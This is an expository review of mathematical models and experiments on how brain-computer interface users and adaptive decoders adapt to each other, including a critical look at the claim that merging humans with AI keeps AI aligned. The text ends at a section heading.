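# Who adapts to whom when humans and learning machines are coupled in closed loops

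## Brain-computer interfaces and the claim that merging keeps AI aligned

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into commands for a device, such as a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. Some BCIs also send signals back into the brain, usually as small electric currents that stand in for touch. Researchers have developed BCIs mainly for people who cannot move or speak because of spinal cord injury, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Related consumer products have begun to appear. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) lists scalp-electrode headbands for mental focus and wristbands that read muscle signals, alongside implants that paralysed people use to operate computers.

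Using a brain-computer interface (BCI) takes practice, and people's brain activity changes as they practise. Many BCIs also contain software that keeps retraining on the user's signals. The user and the software therefore adapt to each other, and it is not obvious which adapts more. Engineers care about this because it affects how well the device works. It also interests people outside engineering because some argue that the way to keep advanced AI under human direction is to join it closely to human brains. BCIs are the closest thing to a working example of this, although they mostly just move cursors and spell out words.

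### One pass round the loop

In much of the research, the user's task is to move a cursor to a target. If the target is to the right, the user tries to move right, perhaps by attempting to move a paralysed hand. This changes the firing rates of neurons in the motor cortex, a region that issues commands for movement. Electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of some of those neurons, and a computer counts the pulses over a short interval. An algorithm called the decoder turns the counts into a cursor velocity. The most common decoders are linear, meaning that they multiply each count by a weight and add up the results (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, 2023). If the cursor drifts upward on its way to the target, the user sees the drift and pushes down a little, which changes the firing rates and so the next velocity.

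In a closed loop, the user sees or feels the result of the decoded signal and responds to it. In an open-loop recording, people move or imagine moving while researchers collect data, and they get no feedback from the decoder. Dadarlat and colleagues report that algorithms that predict movement best on open-loop recordings can bring very little benefit once a user is steering, because users correct the errors they see and, in doing so, produce signals that differ from those in the training data.

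The user's half of the system is the encoder, which maps what the user wants to the signals the user produces. Nobody programs it, and researchers have to infer it from recordings. It consists of the tunings of individual neurons or muscles, meaning how each one's activity varies with the intended direction of movement. A neuron that fires fastest when the user intends to go right and slowest when the user intends to go left has rightward tuning. In a simple linear model, if *x* is the movement the user intends, *E* the encoder and *D* the decoder, then the activity is *u* = *Ex* and the cursor's velocity is *y* = *Du* = *DEx*. The cursor does what the user intends when *DE* leaves *x* unchanged, and many different pairs of *E* and *D* do this.

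In co-adaptation, the encoder and decoder both change during use, each in response to the other. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the user learning to control the system while the decoder adapts to the user's neural patterns. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) points out that engineers fully know and directly control only one of these learners, the decoder. They can influence the person only indirectly, through the decoder or the feedback.

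They can, for example, set the decoder's learning rate, which is how far it changes its parameters at each update. Suppose a decoder weight is 0.6 and the latest data suggest that it should be 1.0. A learning rate of 0.25 moves it a quarter of the way, to 0.7, while a rate of 1 adopts the new value. Madduri and colleagues cite experiments in which people steering an interface with body movements struggled when it adapted rapidly, and formal models predict that badly matched learning rates can keep the user and decoder from settling.

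Retraining a decoder also requires a correct answer to train toward. In a cursor experiment, this is easy to obtain because the researchers know where the target is. They assume that the user was trying to reach it and adjust the decoder to fit. That assumption is the intention label. Outside the laboratory, there is no on-screen target to base it on. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, a study of devices controlled by body movement, warns that this kind of decoder adaptation may not be feasible when the user's goal is less clearly defined.

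### Implants, scalp electrodes and muscle

Electrodes implanted in the cortex can detect the firing of single neurons. The Utah array, the long-standing standard, has up to 96 electrodes, and the implant made by Neuralink has 1,024 on 64 flexible threads, according to *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech interfaces by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026). These implants require brain surgery, and their signals may degrade over months or years. Li (2026) explains in *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* that electroencephalography (EEG), which records from the scalp, avoids surgery but is limited to simple commands because the skull smears fast signals. Madduri and colleagues cite a study of 168 first-time EEG users in which 22 per cent could not achieve efficient control, even with an adaptive decoder.

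Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles from the skin. Muscles amplify the nerve signals that reach them, so the recording is strong relative to its noise. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) trained decoders for a wristband on data from many volunteers. New users could then write text with hand movements at a median of 20.9 words a minute without personal calibration.

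Researchers often use EMG interfaces, which record muscle activity, as stand-ins for brain interfaces. Madduri (2024) explains why in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*. Like a motor BCI, its forearm interface reduces many signals (from 64 electrodes) to a few (a cursor's velocity in two dimensions), and users adapt to it in a closed loop. It also needs no surgery, so it could be tested on fourteen people, whereas most of the studies with penetrating electrodes that Khajehnejad and colleagues tabulate had one participant.

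Muscle signals are an imperfect substitute for brain signals. They have already passed through the spinal cord, the volunteer can feel the contraction, and an able-bodied volunteer has a lifetime's practice using that forearm. EMG experiments are therefore good evidence about how two learners interact, weaker evidence about what the cortex can learn, and no evidence about reading thoughts that a person has not turned into a movement.

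### Four things that can change

If a user hits 60 per cent of targets on Monday and 85 per cent on Friday, the recorded signal, the user's strategy, the decoder and the user's goal could each have changed in between.

The signal changes for reasons unrelated to learning. Electrodes shift slightly in the brain, and the tissue around them scars. The neural activity that accompanies a given movement also changes over days or weeks while the movement stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Wilson, Stein and colleagues say in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that implanted interfaces need frequent recalibration because such changes accumulate. Some occur within minutes. A score can therefore stay steady while the user, the decoder or both compensate a good deal for these changes.

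Strategy is how the user gets the result. When experimenters alter a decoder so the cursor veers to one side, users can counteract the change within tens to hundreds of attempts. Dadarlat and colleagues conclude that users do this largely by re-aiming, which means producing activity patterns they already had, but for different targets. Learning to use a decoder that requires new combinations of neural firing takes days. Users of speech interfaces may adopt other strategies, such as exaggerating whatever features the decoder picks up well, or switching from attempting to articulate a word to imagining its sound.

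The decoder changes when engineers or an automatic procedure resets its weights. Some laboratories do this once a day, but in Madduri's EMG experiment it happened every twenty seconds.

The user's goal is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the experimenter in a cursor task fixes it by telling the volunteer to reach the target. The goal can change when someone writes a message with an interface that proposes whole phrases. A writer who accepts a phrase that is not quite what they had in mind may be saving effort, which is a change of strategy, or may now want to say that instead, which is a change of goal. The two are easy to confuse and should be kept apart. A user who aims to the left of a target in order to hit it has changed strategy to achieve the same goal, and even a large change in brain activity does not by itself show that a person wants something new.

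A better score does not show which of these things happened. In one dimension, the cursor's speed is the intended speed multiplied by *E* and then by *D*. If the product *DE* rises from 0.5 to 1, the decoder's weight may have doubled, the user may be producing twice the activity, or the electrodes may have settled where they pick up twice the signal. All three look identical on the screen. The score can also improve because the user's goal has changed. For example, a writer who accepts every suggested sentence never makes a correction. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the same difficulty in speech interfaces, where the decoder usually works with a language model that predicts which words are likely to follow others. Accuracy may improve because of the user's neural control, decoder updates or a stronger language model, and the language model can hide neural errors by filling in plausible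 words.

Recording the signals as well as the score helps but does not settle the question. Researchers commonly estimate an encoder by fitting a linear relation between the task state and the user's muscle activity over a stretch of time. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, constructs two imaginary users, one who always responds in the same way and one whose responses vary in ways that cancel out within each stretch, and shows that their fitted encoders are identical. The fit can also shift when the user's way of responding has not changed, because a new decoder takes the cursor to different places.

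How far this undermines real experiments depends on the data. A user whose responses were exactly linear would yield the same fit wherever the cursor went, provided it moved in enough directions. Problems arise when data are sparse or when responses are nonlinear or fluctuating, as most people's probably are some of the time. Waggoner also suggests remedies, such as adding small random changes to the decoder and measuring how the user reacts. It is therefore possible to determine who adapted, but only with an experiment designed for that purpose.

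### The merge claim and its premises

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want or ought to want. A merge proposal aims to keep AI aligned by coupling it so tightly to human minds that the two act as one system. Some founders of neurotechnology companies and some writers on AI safety have offered versions of the argument for doing this. People now convey what they want to machines through the narrow channel of typing, speaking and rating answers. Much gets lost, and a capable system may fill the gaps with something nobody wanted. A brain interface could pass on intentions before the person has put them into words. It could also do so continuously, so that the system could detect the person's reaction to each step and correct course at once. If the coupling were tight enough, the argument goes, the AI would be part of the person, much as a hand is, and there would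 be no separate machine whose aims could differ from the person's.

Nobody has built such a merger, so nobody can test the claim whole. It does rest on three premises that existing interfaces can test:

- Tighter coupling carries a person's intentions more faithfully.
- The person's aims stay put while the machine adapts to them.
- A machine that adapts to a person thereby serves that person.

The premise about faithfulness has real support. Madduri and colleagues cite several BCI studies in which updating the decoder in the closed loop improved performance over open-loop calibration, and implants allow much richer control than scalp electrodes do. But fidelity also depends heavily on what the machine decodes. Attempted movements of the mouth or hand are closer than meanings to what the person is trying to do at that moment. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that decoders that target meanings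 rely more on language models, so the output can be fluent even when the brain data barely constrain it. If that is right, an interface that tries to decode thought rather than movement could convey intentions less faithfully.

Experiments with brain-computer interfaces already show that users change a great deal, but not whether their aims change. When the decoder is fixed, patterns of neural activity reorganise to align with it. This is a change in how people get what they want, so its implications for the merge claim are less clear than they seem. A task in which the experimenter supplies the goal cannot reveal whether what people want also changes.

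The premise that a machine serves a person by adapting to them may fail because the machine can adapt only to what it can measure. Intention labels, scores and the user's acceptance of suggestions are all substitutes for what the person wants. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for adaptive assistance that improves a short-term measure while worsening an outcome that the user or clinician had specified beforehand. In rehabilitation, for example, a robot that completes a patient's arm movement raises the completion rate but removes some of the effort that helps the patient relearn the movement. Nagarajan does not oppose assistance, which reduces fatigue and speeds up communication. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, so it does not establish how often the premise fails.

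The evidence comes from very different kinds of work. Mathematical models show what two learners would do if they followed stated rules, including whether they would ever settle, but cannot show that people follow those rules. In experiments with healthy volunteers, researchers can set the decoder's learning rate and watch users respond, though usually in short sessions and always with a goal that someone else has chosen. In monkeys with implants, researchers can follow neurons over days and weeks, so they have a better chance of telling drift from learning. Trials with paralysed people show what lasts in daily use for the person's own purposes, though often in only one or two people. When an AI supplies part of the action, careful comparisons can measure how much it supplies. Only studies of judgement, preference and the sense of self test directly whether what the person wants has changed,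 and few of those involve a brain interface. Almost all the decoders in this work are also far simpler than the AI in merge proposals, so applying the results to those proposals takes an argument as well as data.

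## Mathematical models of a user and a decoder that both learn

In a mathematical model, the modeler specifies both learners, so the user's encoder does not have to be inferred from recordings. But the modeler must also choose what the user is trying to do and how the user learns. Differences between models' results usually come from those choices.

Madduri, with Samuel Burden and Amy Orsborn, models co-adaptation as a game in which the user and the decoder each minimize a cost function, but each controls only half of the loop. Orsborn told UW ECE, the news service of Orsborn's University of Washington department, that engineers had previously designed co-adaptive interfaces ad hoc. The thesis solves the game for equal effort penalties. Other figures for this game are calculated here from the same equations unless credited to a source.

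### One signal and one target

The smallest version has one signal, one decoder weight and a target at τ = 1 on a line. The user sends a signal *u* = *E*τ and the decoder places the cursor at *y* = *Du*, so the cursor lands at *DE*. (In this version the decoder sets the cursor's position, not its velocity.) The squared error is (1 − *DE*)². Any pair with *DE* = 1 would bring the error to zero, however hard the user had to strain, so Madduri charges each side for effort as well:

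- User's cost: (1 − *DE*)² + λE·*E*²
- Decoder's cost: (1 − *DE*)² + λD·*D*²

The penalties λE and λD set how heavily effort counts relative to error. The user's effort represents the amount of muscle or neural activity. For the decoder, "effort" is a looser term for the size of its weights, which the penalty keeps small.

The user's best *E* is the one at which the slope of the user's cost is zero, and the same goes for the decoder's *D*. That gives two equations:

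- *D*(1 − *DE*) = λE·*E*
- *E*(1 − *DE*) = λD·*D*

A pair that satisfies both is a Nash equilibrium, where neither learner can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose the penalties are equal, with λE = λD = λ. Dividing one equation by the other gives *E*² = *D*², and putting *E* = *D* into either gives 1 − *E*² = λ. So *E* = *D* = ±√(1 − λ). The two signs are conventions that work equally well. With the negative sign, the user pushes left to mean right and the decoder reads left as right, so the cursor still goes right.

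With λ = 0.25, both parameters settle at about 0.87 and the cursor stops at 0.75, three quarters of the way to the target. The remaining gap counts as an error for both sides. If each raised its parameter to 0.94, the cursor would reach 0.875 and each side's cost would fall from 0.25 to 0.234. Neither does so, because a side's extra effort adds only to its own cost, while the smaller error benefits both.

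Larger penalties stop the cursor farther short of the target, and above λ = 1 both sides settle at zero. Each side's cost is λ at the nonzero equilibrium and 1 (the full error) when both do nothing, so above λ = 1 doing nothing has the lower cost. The pair *E* = *D* = 0 also solves the two equations at lower penalties, because the user's activity cannot reduce the error when the decoder's weight is zero, and raising the weight cannot reduce it when the user sends no signal. But below λ = 1 this solution is unstable, and any small activity drives both sides away from zero.

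Real interfaces have many signals. Madduri simulated ten channels at λ = 0.25, with the target jumping between −1 and 1, and the cursor again approached a point three quarters of the way to the target. With several channels, many combinations of encoder and decoder give that result, so two users could finish with the same score but quite different patterns of activity.

In this game, the user and decoder have the same goal for the cursor. Their cost functions share an error term, and each effort term contains only one side's parameter, so a single function decreases whenever either side lowers its own cost. This makes it a potential game, and games with opposed goals can behave very differently. Madduri chose shared goals because designers presumably want the decoder to help the user, but acknowledges in the thesis that aligning the two cost functions perfectly may be impossible when nobody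 knows what the user cares about or how much.

### Moving the work without moving the cursor

The penalties need not be equal. Multiplying the two equations gives (1 − *DE*)² = λE·λD, and dividing them gives *E*²/*D*² = λD/λE. So:

- *DE* = 1 − √(λE·λD)
- *E*/*D* = √(λD/λE)

The cursor's resting place depends only on the product of the penalties, and the division of labour only on their ratio.

| User's penalty λE | Decoder's penalty λD | *E* | *D* | Cursor stops at | Squared error | User's effort *E*² |
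|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Swapping penalties of 0.1 and 0.4 between the user and the decoder leaves the squared error at 0.04, but the user produces twice the signal with the lower penalty, which the model counts as four times the effort. The user's total loss is 0.2 in both cases because the higher penalty weights each unit of effort four times as heavily.

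An engineer cannot swap the penalties, because λE belongs to the person, but can set the decoder's penalty, λD. For a user whose penalty is 0.1, raising the decoder's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the user's effort from 0.9 to 1.6, and the cursor comes to rest slightly further from the target. The user makes up for most of what the decoder stops doing. Lowering the decoder's penalty towards zero steadily reduces the user's effort and makes the decoder's weight grow without limit. This has no drawback in this version of the model only because it leaves out noise, which a large weight would amplify along with the signal. Madduri later tested the effect of the penalty with muscle signals from volunteers.

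The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, chooses in anticipation of the other's best response. If λ = 0.25 for both and the decoder leads, it does best by cutting its weight from 0.87 to 0.74, because the user will make up some of the difference. The user's parameter rises to 0.93, and the cursor stops at 0.69 instead of 0.75. The decoder's cost falls from 0.25 to 0.235, and the user's rises to 0.315. Both sides still have the same target, and the decoder shifts some of its work to the user only because it can predict the user's response.

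This result need not be a concern, because designers choose the decoder's effort penalty. A decoder's foresight can also help the user. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) modelled the user and decoder as two controllers with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In simulation, a decoder update rule that accounted for the fact that the user was also adapting improved the course of co-adaptation. Madduri suggests that the right leader may depend on the stage of use. A decoder that follows the user makes the first sessions less discouraging, and one that leads might later guide the user towards a better strategy or towards movements that aid recovery after an injury.

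### How fast each side can safely learn

In Madduri's model, the user and the decoder both learn by gradient descent. At each step, a learner calculates how steeply its cost changes with its own parameter, multiplies that slope by its learning rate (αE for the user, αD for the decoder), and adjusts the parameter by that amount in the direction that lowers its cost. Calculating the slope requires knowing the other side's parameter, so Madduri also simulated a version in which each learner makes small random changes to its own parameter and observes how its cost changes. All 100 runs of this version with low learning rates approached the predicted equilibrium. Madduri acknowledges that it is debatable whether a brain could compute the slope of its own cost.

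Madduri finds that when the penalty λ is 0.5, the user and decoder settle as long as each learning rate is below 1. At this penalty, the user's rate does not affect the limit on the decoder's rate, but at other penalties the two limits interact.

To see how, take λ = 0.25 again and let *e* and *d* be small errors in *E* and *D*, measured from the equilibrium. The slope of the user's cost is then about 2*e* + *d*, and the slope of the decoder's is about 2*d* + *e*. One round of learning gives:

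- new *e* = *e* − αE(2*e* + *d*)
- new *d* = *d* − αD(2*d* + *e*)

Each side's correction contains the other side's error. (At λ = 0.5 those cross terms vanish.) For rates between 0 and 1, the errors die away only if

4 − 4(αE + αD) + 3αE·αD > 0.

The decoder's rate must stay below about 0.97 when the user's rate is 0.1, below 0.80 when it is 0.5, and below about 0.31 when it is 0.9. These limits and the inequality are worked out here from the model and apply to small disturbances near the equilibrium.

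Tuning one learner alone can be misleading. A decoder rate of 0.5 is ideal if the user does not learn, because it takes the decoder to its best setting in a single step. A user with a rate of 0.9 would also settle with a fixed decoder, after oscillating for a while. But when both learn at these rates, a small disturbance grows by about 18 per cent a round and changes direction each time, because each learner is correcting for a setting the other has already changed.

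In these units, a user or decoder with a rate above 0.5 overshoots its best setting, and if neither overshoots, the noise-free model always settles. Many practical decoders move only part of the way towards their latest estimate and should therefore be stable, but the model leaves out the noise in those estimates. Merel and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off: a decoder that adapts slowly has enough data to take good steps but lags behind a user who is exploring, while one that adapts quickly follows noise in the data.

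Müller and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They modelled the human and the machine as linear systems that minimise a shared cost function, with each continually estimating the other's parameters. They also tested the idea on people using a mouse for a one-dimensional tracking task with distorted control. Intermediate learning rates gave the best performance and the best behavioural ratings. The intermediate range presumably varies between people, and an engineer who sets the decoder's learning rate does not know the user's.

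### Whether the decoder needs to learn at all

If the user is going to learn anyway, an engineer might build a good decoder and keep it fixed. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, co-adaptation cannot perform better than the best possible fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user.

Each pair of encoder and decoder produces some amount of error. In co-adaptation, the user and the decoder take turns changing to reduce that error, but however they do so, they cannot get below the lowest error that any pair produces. If an engineer can calculate which pair produces the lowest error, the engineer can install its decoder on the first day and let the user adapt to it. In the small game above, with λ = 0.25 and the decoder's weight fixed at 0.87, the user's best response is also 0.87, which is where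 the two would have ended up by adapting together.

To calculate the lowest point, though, the engineer must know a lot. Merel and colleagues assume that the user knows the aim is to minimise mean squared error and is motivated to pursue it. They also assume linear encoding and a Kalman filter, a standard decoder that combines the latest neural activity with a prediction from the cursor's previous state. They limit the strength of the neural signal relative to its noise, since otherwise the best encoder would have neurons firing infinitely fast. They also penalise encoders that would change the correlations between neurons too much, because several studies suggest that people find these hard to learn. They acknowledge that the approach could fail if the calculation is intractable, or if nobody can characterise the user's objective or the limits on the user's learning. They add, fairly, that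 co-adaptive decoders implicitly depend on much the same assumptions.

The same paper tests whether people can learn a decoder chosen in this way. Four volunteers stood in front of a motion-tracking camera, and their movements drove six channels of artificial neural activity that controlled a cursor on a line. The researchers put most of the noise on the natural movement and left an unnatural one clean. In one condition, the best way to move the cursor sideways was to move the right hand up and down. After a few minutes of free exploration, the volunteers nearly always hit targets faster with the precomputed decoder than with one fitted to their natural movements. The clearest exception, which supports the theory, came in a condition where the distance between the hands carried the clean signal. Two volunteers happened to move only one hand while the natural decoder was being fitted, which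 changed the distance between their hands. Their natural decoder therefore already used the clean channel, and the precomputed one could improve on it only slightly.

This is good evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar fixed decoder, at least in one dimension. Neither decoder adapted while the volunteers were using it, so this does not test co-adaptation. The simulated neurons were also designed to satisfy the model's assumptions, as acknowledged in the paper.

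Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, objects that the decoder generally does not know what the user intended or how bad each outcome is for the user (the loss function). Rabadi's setting is broader, covering any case in which a person chooses among countable outputs through a learning algorithm, such as a search engine. Rabadi proves that co-adaptation beats a given fixed decoder with high probability if the user's total loss during co-adaptation, plus a safety margin, is less than the lowest loss the user could expect with that fixed decoder.

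The margin is ℓ·M·√(2*T* log(2/δ)). Here *T* is the number of steps, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, ℓ is how much one changed step can alter the total loss, and M grows with how strongly successive steps depend on one another. Suppose that each error adds 1 to the total loss, that steps are independent and that δ is 5 per cent. The margin is then about 86 errors over 1,000 steps and about 272 over 10,000. In real messages and movements, successive steps depend strongly on one another, so the practical margin would be larger.

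This theorem is modest, because its condition nearly assumes its conclusion that co-adaptation is better. Rabadi also concedes that the expected loss with the fixed decoder is usually unknown, though it might be possible to approximate. The choice of comparison is more useful. Merel and colleagues compare end points against the best possible fixed decoder, whereas Rabadi adds up losses during learning and compares them with those of whichever fixed decoder is available. Both results can therefore be true of the same interface, since a fixed decoder might be the best option after a month of practice but work badly for the first week. The first week matters because people may give up on a device that is hard to use. Madduri cites research in which people abandoned more than 40 per cent of upper-limb prostheses, partly for this reason.

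### Where the correct answer comes from

In the models so far, the decoder has been given the target's position. In practice it learns from examples, and each example needs an intention label. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning* that this is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert, called the oracle, who supplies a good action for each situation. In a brain interface, the situation is the current neural activity together with the position of the cursor or arm, and the action is the next small movement.

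The oracle in this case is a rule that somebody wrote, as in an influential training method called ReFIT. Researchers first record a monkey's neurons while it reaches with its own arm, and they fit a decoder to those movements. The monkey then uses that decoder to steer a cursor, which strays from a direct path to the target. Before retraining, the researchers rotate every recorded cursor velocity to point straight at the target, in effect treating every deviation as the decoder's error. If the cursor was moving up and to the right at 5 centimetres a second when the target lay directly to the right, the label becomes 5 centimetres a second to the right.

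Rotating a velocity makes little sense for an arm with many joints, because many postures put the hand in the same place. Merel and colleagues replace the rotation with an optimal-control program that calculates the best next movement of every joint, given the goal. In their simulations, a virtual monkey arm with 26 joint angles learned to reach for a wand and touch it with two fingers after a few dozen reaches. They generated the neural activity from the program's output, so the labels were guaranteed to be correct.

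In each round of training, the user makes a reach with the current decoder, the oracle labels each moment of it, and the decoder retrains. This matters because a poor decoder takes the cursor to places where a good one would never take it, and the decoder has to learn how to bring it back. Early on, some systems also blend the oracle into the control, so that part of each movement comes from the user and part from the machine's assumption about the goal. This spares the user some frustration, but early success then partly reflects that assumption.

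The paper compares ways of retraining the decoder by their regret, which is the extra error accumulated over *K* reaches relative to using the best fixed decoder from the start. If the decoder refits itself to all the data so far, the bound on regret grows only as the logarithm of *K*. With small gradient steps, the bound generally grows as the square root of *K*. If the decoder takes a moving average of recent estimates, it keeps discarding useful old data, so regret can grow in proportion to *K* and the average error per reach may never fall to the optimum.

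That ranking assumes that the user's tuning stays fixed. If the user is also learning, old data describe tuning the user no longer has, so forgetting those data may be an advantage. The paper makes the same point about changing parameters but leaves the combination with user learning to future work. Madduri's muscle interface used a moving average of this kind.

Some kinds of label error do much more harm than others, and random error does the least. Merel and colleagues simulated users whose real intention was the oracle's answer mixed with a random movement. Performance declined gradually, even when the random part was as large as the oracle's part.

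When the labels have a constant error, so that the user's intention always points 20 degrees to the left of the label, the decoder learns to remove the 20 degrees. In simulation it performed as well as a decoder trained on correct labels, but performance here means moving where the label points. The user would want this correction if they were imagining a skewed movement in order to hit the target, but not if they meant to go 20 degrees to the left. In the second case, the decoder has learned to prevent the movement they want but still scores just as well. The neural data and the labels are the same in both cases, so the decoder cannot learn from them whether the skew is a strategy or a goal. A real user would presumably notice and resist, but this analysis holds the user's tuning fixed.

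The remaining kind of error depends on the situation. Merel and colleagues describe it without simulating it, and they doubt that such systematic errors would often arise from one step to the next. Mistaking which target the user wants does produce this kind of error, though they may well be right about a laboratory with a single target on the screen. Suppose the presumed target is straight ahead and the one the user wants is a centimetre to the side of it. The label is wrong by about 6 degrees from ten centimetres away and by 45 degrees from one centimetre away. It is therefore nearly right for most of the journey but badly wrong at the end, where the choice is made. Merel and colleagues suggest adding a reward for reaching the goal when labels are unreliable. This helps if the system can tell that the user succeeded, which again requires knowing the goal. Researchers running trials with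 paralysed people have had to infer the goal from behaviour.

### Doing without a known goal

*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) criticises earlier models, including those of Merel, Müller and Madduri, for requiring a known task and a known intention. De Santis's model uses no labels. Its interface turns eight body-movement signals into the two coordinates of a cursor without any information about targets, and gradually adjusts to pick up the directions in which the user moves most. The simulated user, meanwhile, repeats actions that produce a visible effect. The reward for an action is the share of the movement that reaches the cursor, so a movement that the interface ignores receives no reward.

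De Santis simulated 400 combinations of learning rates, 20 times each. When the interface stayed fixed, the two main directions of the user's movement ended up an average of at least 40 degrees from those the interface could detect. When both sides adapted, the average gap was 11.5 degrees, and when they learned at the same rate it was under 1 degree. Results were worst when the interface learned fast and the user slowly, or when the user learned very fast and the interface slowly. De Santis recommends erring on the side of a slow interface. The paper also notes that another group found unequal rates more likely to produce stability, so the advice to match rates is not settled.

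In the simulations, the user generally changed more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one. How far the interface moved depended much more on the user's learning rate than on its own, and it moved about 10 degrees further with fast-learning users than with slow ones. Because each side's change was partly a product of the other's, it is difficult to separate their contributions.

De Santis presents the results as empirical proof that co-adaptation is better than adaptation by the user alone. This does not contradict Merel and colleagues, because De Santis's simulated user does not learn optimally. It reinforces whatever worked recently and easily gets stuck with a mediocre solution. Real people seem to do the same. When De Santis gave the model movement data from ten people who had used such an interface, it tracked the direction of their movements with an average error of about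 12 degrees. If users get stuck, a decoder that adapts to them is worth having even where a perfect fixed decoder exists in theory.

The model's measure of success is narrow, however. An interface is efficient in this sense if little of the user's movement is wasted, even if it does nothing the user wants. When the simulated user was left to reinforce its own most frequent actions, it also moved less and less until its range of movement shrank to nothing. De Santis added a correction that kept the user's movements vigorous and spread over at least two dimensions, on the grounds that a real user would be motivated to produce them. The correction supplied some of the effect of having a goal, although the model was built to work without goals.

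### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify how people learn. Madduri's user learns at a single constant rate, with no separate processes for quick adjustment and slow consolidation, and each signal channel adapts independently of the others. Merel's fixed-decoder result describes where learning ends but gives little information about how long it takes. De Santis leaves out deliberate planning, so the model can't represent a user who realises that the interface has changed and decides to try something else. Most of the models are linear. Researchers could add these missing features without changing the basic approach, and for cursor control they may matter more than anything else the models leave out.

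A harder omission is that none of these models lets the user's goal change because of what the machine does. Madduri gives the user a target, Merel and colleagues give the user an objective, and De Santis leaves the goal out.

A small change to Madduri's game shows why this matters. For a target at distance τ and equal penalties, the cursor stops at τ − λ/τ, so with λ = 0.25 and a target at 1, it stops at 0.75. If the user gets used to this and adopts 0.75 as the new target, the error disappears, but the closer target gives less reason for effort, and the cursor settles at about 0.42. If the user accepts that as well, the target is too close to justify any effort, and both the user's and the decoder's effort drop to zero. Each time the user lowers the goal, the measured error falls to zero, until the target itself is zero. This collapse depends on how the model penalizes effort and should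 not be read as a forecast about people. It does show that an error measured against the user's current goal can reach zero while the user gets less and less of what they originally wanted.

At least one recent framework allows for this kind of change. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface as a repeating chain from intention to neural activity, recorded signal, decoded intention and then the next intention. In its equations, the next intention depends on both the present one and the decoder's output. The paper mostly uses this to claim that feedback changes how the brain represents intentions, and the equation does not specify how strongly the output affects the next intention, or in which direction.

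The size of that pull would affect even simple accuracy figures. Imagine a decoder that offers a user one of two words and picks the intended one 80 per cent of the time. When it picks the other, the user accepts it half the time. If researchers ask afterwards whether the output was what the user wanted, the user will say yes 90 per cent of the time, although the decoder's accuracy is still 80 per cent. If the decoder then retrains on the words the user accepted, it will treat half of its mistakes as correct answers. To detect this, researchers would need to record the intended word before the decoder offers one.

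## Experiments with healthy volunteers and adaptive algorithms

Each of the models above assumes a rule for how people respond to a changing machine. To test such a rule, researchers need to know the person's goal, which is easiest if they assign it. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) gave volunteers and a machine different goals, then checked whether the pair reached an outcome that game theory predicts.

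### A game in which the goals differ

People recruited through a crowdsourcing site moved a mouse or a finger from side to side and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their position, *h*, which ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and on a number they could not see, *m*, which the machine chose. Each of the three experiments had a different group of 20 people and lasted 10 to 14 minutes. The researchers recorded neither brain nor muscle signals, so the results concern adaptive machines in general rather than BCIs in particular.

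The bar showed the person's cost, and the machine had a cost of its own:

- Person's cost: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125
- Machine's cost: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

If *m* is fixed, the person's cost is lowest at *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. For any given *h*, the machine's cost is lowest at *m* = *h*. Both conditions hold only when *h* and *m* are −0.2, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If *m* instead matches *h* instantly, the person's cost becomes 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, because the person's best choice takes the machine's reaction into account.

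Putting each outcome into the two functions gives these costs:

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the person | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Best for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other responds | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.043 |

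Chasnov and colleagues designed the functions to keep these outcomes far apart, so it would be easy to tell which one people had reached. In a real prosthesis, the outcomes might be so close together that the difference hardly matters.

### How the machine's speed changes the outcome

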